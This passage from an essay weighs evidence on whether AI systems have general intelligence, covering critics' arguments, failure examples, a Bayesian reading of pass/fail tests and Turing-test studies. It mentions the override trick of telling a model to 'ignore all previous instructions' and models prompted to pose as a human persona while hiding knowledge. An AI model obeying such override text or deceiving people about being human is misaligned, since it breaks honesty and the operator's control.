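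*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) also argues that available benchmarks leave out some of the requirements for general intelligence. The blog post *Turing cycles* goes further and questions whether general intelligence is a single thing to measure. It describes human-level intelligence as a grab bag of abilities, so the answer to the question in the essay's title is yes in one sense and no in another. An evaluator can still get a definite answer by stating which abilities she means and how she weights them.

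### Replies about mechanism

Other critics would not change their minds no matter what tasks a system could do. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, compares AI systems to stage magicians, who can only imitate magic however good their act becomes. He thinks computers process symbols without grasping what they mean. Tricking a program into a mistake can sometimes expose this, but he would consider a program that made no such mistakes only a more convincing imitation.

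The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting on Daily Nous, imagines a giant look-up table that contains a good reply to every possible typed message. It would pass any written test without being intelligent. Nobody could build one, but he thinks the example still shows that good answers alone don't amount to intelligence. He adds that when we judge people by their behaviour, we rightly take into account that they have human brains.

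*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), a letter to *Nature*, argues that we can sufficiently explain what language models do by the fact that developers built them to predict text. It says we have no such explanation for people, so we attribute their behaviour to intelligence. By this standard, people's claim to intelligence seems to depend on our ignorance, because if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, we would have a mechanical explanation for people's behaviour too.

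One contributor to Leiter Reports argues that we can ask whether an AI system acts skilfully without first deciding whether it is conscious.

If these objections to the behavioural evidence are right, a perfect score on a well-drawn sample of tasks wouldn't prove intelligence. But they aren't evidence about how many tasks a system can do, so they can't settle whether its competence is broad.

Some arguments about how AI systems reach their answers can be recast as arguments about which tasks to test. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as people, but they stayed confident when the evidence was sparse or conflicting, while people became less sure. The three critics treat this difference as a sign of a different underlying process. Evaluators can also measure the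 models' overconfidence by including questions with missing evidence and scoring the confidence of the answers.

### Arguments from failure

Critics of AI can select examples too. A 2025 forum post called o3's 3% score on ARC-AGI-2 clear evidence that the best models fell far short of human-level general intelligence, but added that a human-level score would not show that a model had it. The post made the same argument about hangman. OpenAI's o4-mini had chosen the word "butterfly" and then told the post's writer that it contained no B, but the post said that a later model's success at hangman wouldn't make it AGI.

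o3's score of 3% showed that it was far behind people on puzzles designed to be hard for AI, but did not measure how far it was from human-level ability in general. The hangman failure was even less reliable evidence, because another reader tried the game with o4-mini, which played correctly.

Kaj Sotala defends a similar asymmetry in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*. He collected simple problems that models from 2024 and 2025 got wrong. OpenAI's o1 kept losing at noughts and crosses to the same strategy. In a story Claude helped him write, a character left an object in a jacket in a closet and later touched it in her pocket.

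He also gave five models a sliding puzzle on a three-by-three grid and asked for the fewest moves that would solve it. All five made illegal moves. GPT-4.5 gave 30 moves as the minimum, although an online solver had found a solution in 15.

Sotala considers these failures strong evidence that current methods won't produce AGI without a breakthrough, because the models had not learned to solve such simple problems from all their other training. But he says that if future models solve all his examples, this will provide "zero evidence" that they can reach AGI, since companies can easily train a model on any problem he publishes.

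#### Is the asymmetry justified?

If failing a test is evidence against an ability, passing the same test under the same conditions must be evidence for it. Suppose we think a model has a 50% chance of generalising well. Suppose also that models that generalise well pass a new puzzle 90% of the time, while other models pass it 30% of the time. If the model fails the puzzle, the probability that it generalises well falls from 50% to 12.5%. If it passes, the probability rises from 50% to 75%.

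If companies train on the puzzle once it is public, a model that generalises well might pass 95% of the time and one that doesn't might pass 90% of the time. A success would then raise the probability that the model generalises well only from 50% to about 51%. Sotala is therefore nearly right about the exact problems in his post.

He would be wrong to dismiss success on new problems of the same kind. If his diagnosis is correct, a model trained on his sliding puzzle should still struggle with other simple problems it hasn't seen. If it solves those too, the diagnosis becomes less likely. Discounting success is harder to justify in the case of the forum post, because the official test puzzles were private. A high score would be some evidence even if the model had trained on similar puzzles.

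The first half of Sotala's argument has a different weakness. People who try enough problems, like the tester who searched for a week, will probably find some that even a capable model fails, so readers need to know how many problems they tried.

The sliding puzzle is better evidence than most of the other examples because all five models failed it. But Claude solved it after Sotala first asked how one would solve such a puzzle in general. Claude named a suitable algorithm, and when he then gave it the puzzle, it wrote and ran a program that found the 15-move solution. So Claude could find a good method but didn't do so unprompted, which is a narrower weakness than being unable to solve the puzzle.

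Chen and colleagues risk the reverse asymmetry if they count an olympiad medal as evidence of general intelligence but excuse every failure as a mistake people also make. The philosopher Elisa Freschi objected on Daily Nous that models make completely different mistakes from people. To answer her, Chen and colleagues would need to show that people fail the same items about as often as models do.

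### When the questioner chooses the tasks

In the Turing test, a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 as a test that could cover almost any field of human endeavour. Task selection is adversarial because the questioner chooses tasks during the conversation and can follow up any sign of weakness. The person's answers provide a comparison for the machine's. The results depend on how well the questioner searches for weaknesses.

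For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 students and 158 online workers. Each questioner talked to a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. If the questioners had been guessing, they would have chosen the AI system as the person half the time.

| System | Share of games in which questioners took it for the human |
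|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a particular character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, told to play the same character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, without the character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without the character | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without the character | 21% |

Telling GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who used slang and knew internet culture doubled its score. The test therefore measured the model's acting more than the breadth of its abilities. Some questioners identified the real person by what she didn't know, so a model also has to hide knowledge to do well.

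The questioners didn't search very hard for weaknesses. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes and contained eight messages. Questioners made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. GPT-4.5 is one of the models that failed Sotala's sliding puzzle, but small talk wouldn't reveal that weakness.

#### Experts and longer conversations

An expert would probably do better, because she would know which questions to ask. The most accurate questioners in the 2025 experiment said something bizarre to see how the other side reacted, or used known tricks such as telling it to ignore all previous instructions. But the evidence on expertise is mixed. Jones and Bergen's *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) found that people who knew more about language models or had played more games were better at spotting the machine, while in the 2025 experiment knowledge of language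 models made no consistent difference. Neither result shows how well specialists would do with a prepared list of weaknesses.

More time should help a questioner who uses it well. Suppose each small-talk question has a 5% chance of exposing the machine. Four questions would expose it about 19% of the time, and 60 questions about 95% of the time. If an expert's questions each had a 30% chance, four of them would expose it 76% of the time.

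Researchers have little direct evidence on this. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) found that the length of an online discussion had no significant effect on how well people told real discussions from generated ones, but those people read finished discussions and couldn't ask questions. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that players recognised bots 60% of the time in Human or Not?, an online game with two-minute chats. The game used different models and a different format from the 2025 experiment, so comparing the two results doesn't show the effect of an extra three minutes.

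Even if experts always identified the machine, that wouldn't show that it lacked general intelligence. When a model obeys an instruction to ignore its previous instructions, experts can tell that it is a language model, but not which cognitive tasks it can't do. Shane Legg's proposed search for weak points avoids this problem because the system doesn't have to pass for a person.

### What each kind of evidence permits

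People who cite a failure often also claim that it is common, that all AI systems share it, or that it will last. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

| Evidence | Does the limit exist? | How common is it? | Do other systems share it? | Will it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One failure that someone found by searching | Perhaps; it could be a slip | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Repeated failures on new items, with control conditions | Yes, under those conditions | Known only for that kind of task | Unknown | Probably, while its cause remains |
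| The same failure in several systems, on sound items | Yes | Unknown | Yes, among the systems tested | Unknown; developers may be able to fix a shared cause |
| A list of successes | Not on those tasks; others remain open | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| A broad sample | Yes, if it is common enough to appear | Yes, for the stated task universe | Yes, if several systems take the same tasks | Unknown until later systems take a new sample |
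| A Turing test with untrained questioners | Only if their questions expose it | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| A later system passes the published items | Not on those items | Unknown | Unknown | Unclear; the developer may have trained on them |
| A later system passes new items of the same kind | Not for that system, or only in a weaker form | Known only for that kind of task | Unknown | No, it has at least weakened |

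Whether a limit will last is the hardest of these to establish, because that depends on its cause. In the discussion on Leiter Reports, one critic described an experiment by the statistician Gary Smith, who asked several models to draw a possum with some of its body parts labelled. They drew the animal well but misplaced the labels, so that "ear" might point to a foot. The critic thought the models lacked a child's experience of real animals. Another contributor, who works on computer vision, thought the errors arose because developers train a model's language and image parts separately and then join them. He expected models to pass the test within one to three years.

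If the second explanation is right, training the parts together should fix the labels even if the model never gains experience of the physical world. If the first is right, the model should still mislabel animals and objects whose labelled pictures it hasn't seen. An evaluator could find out which is right by asking for new labelled drawings before and after a developer trains the parts together.
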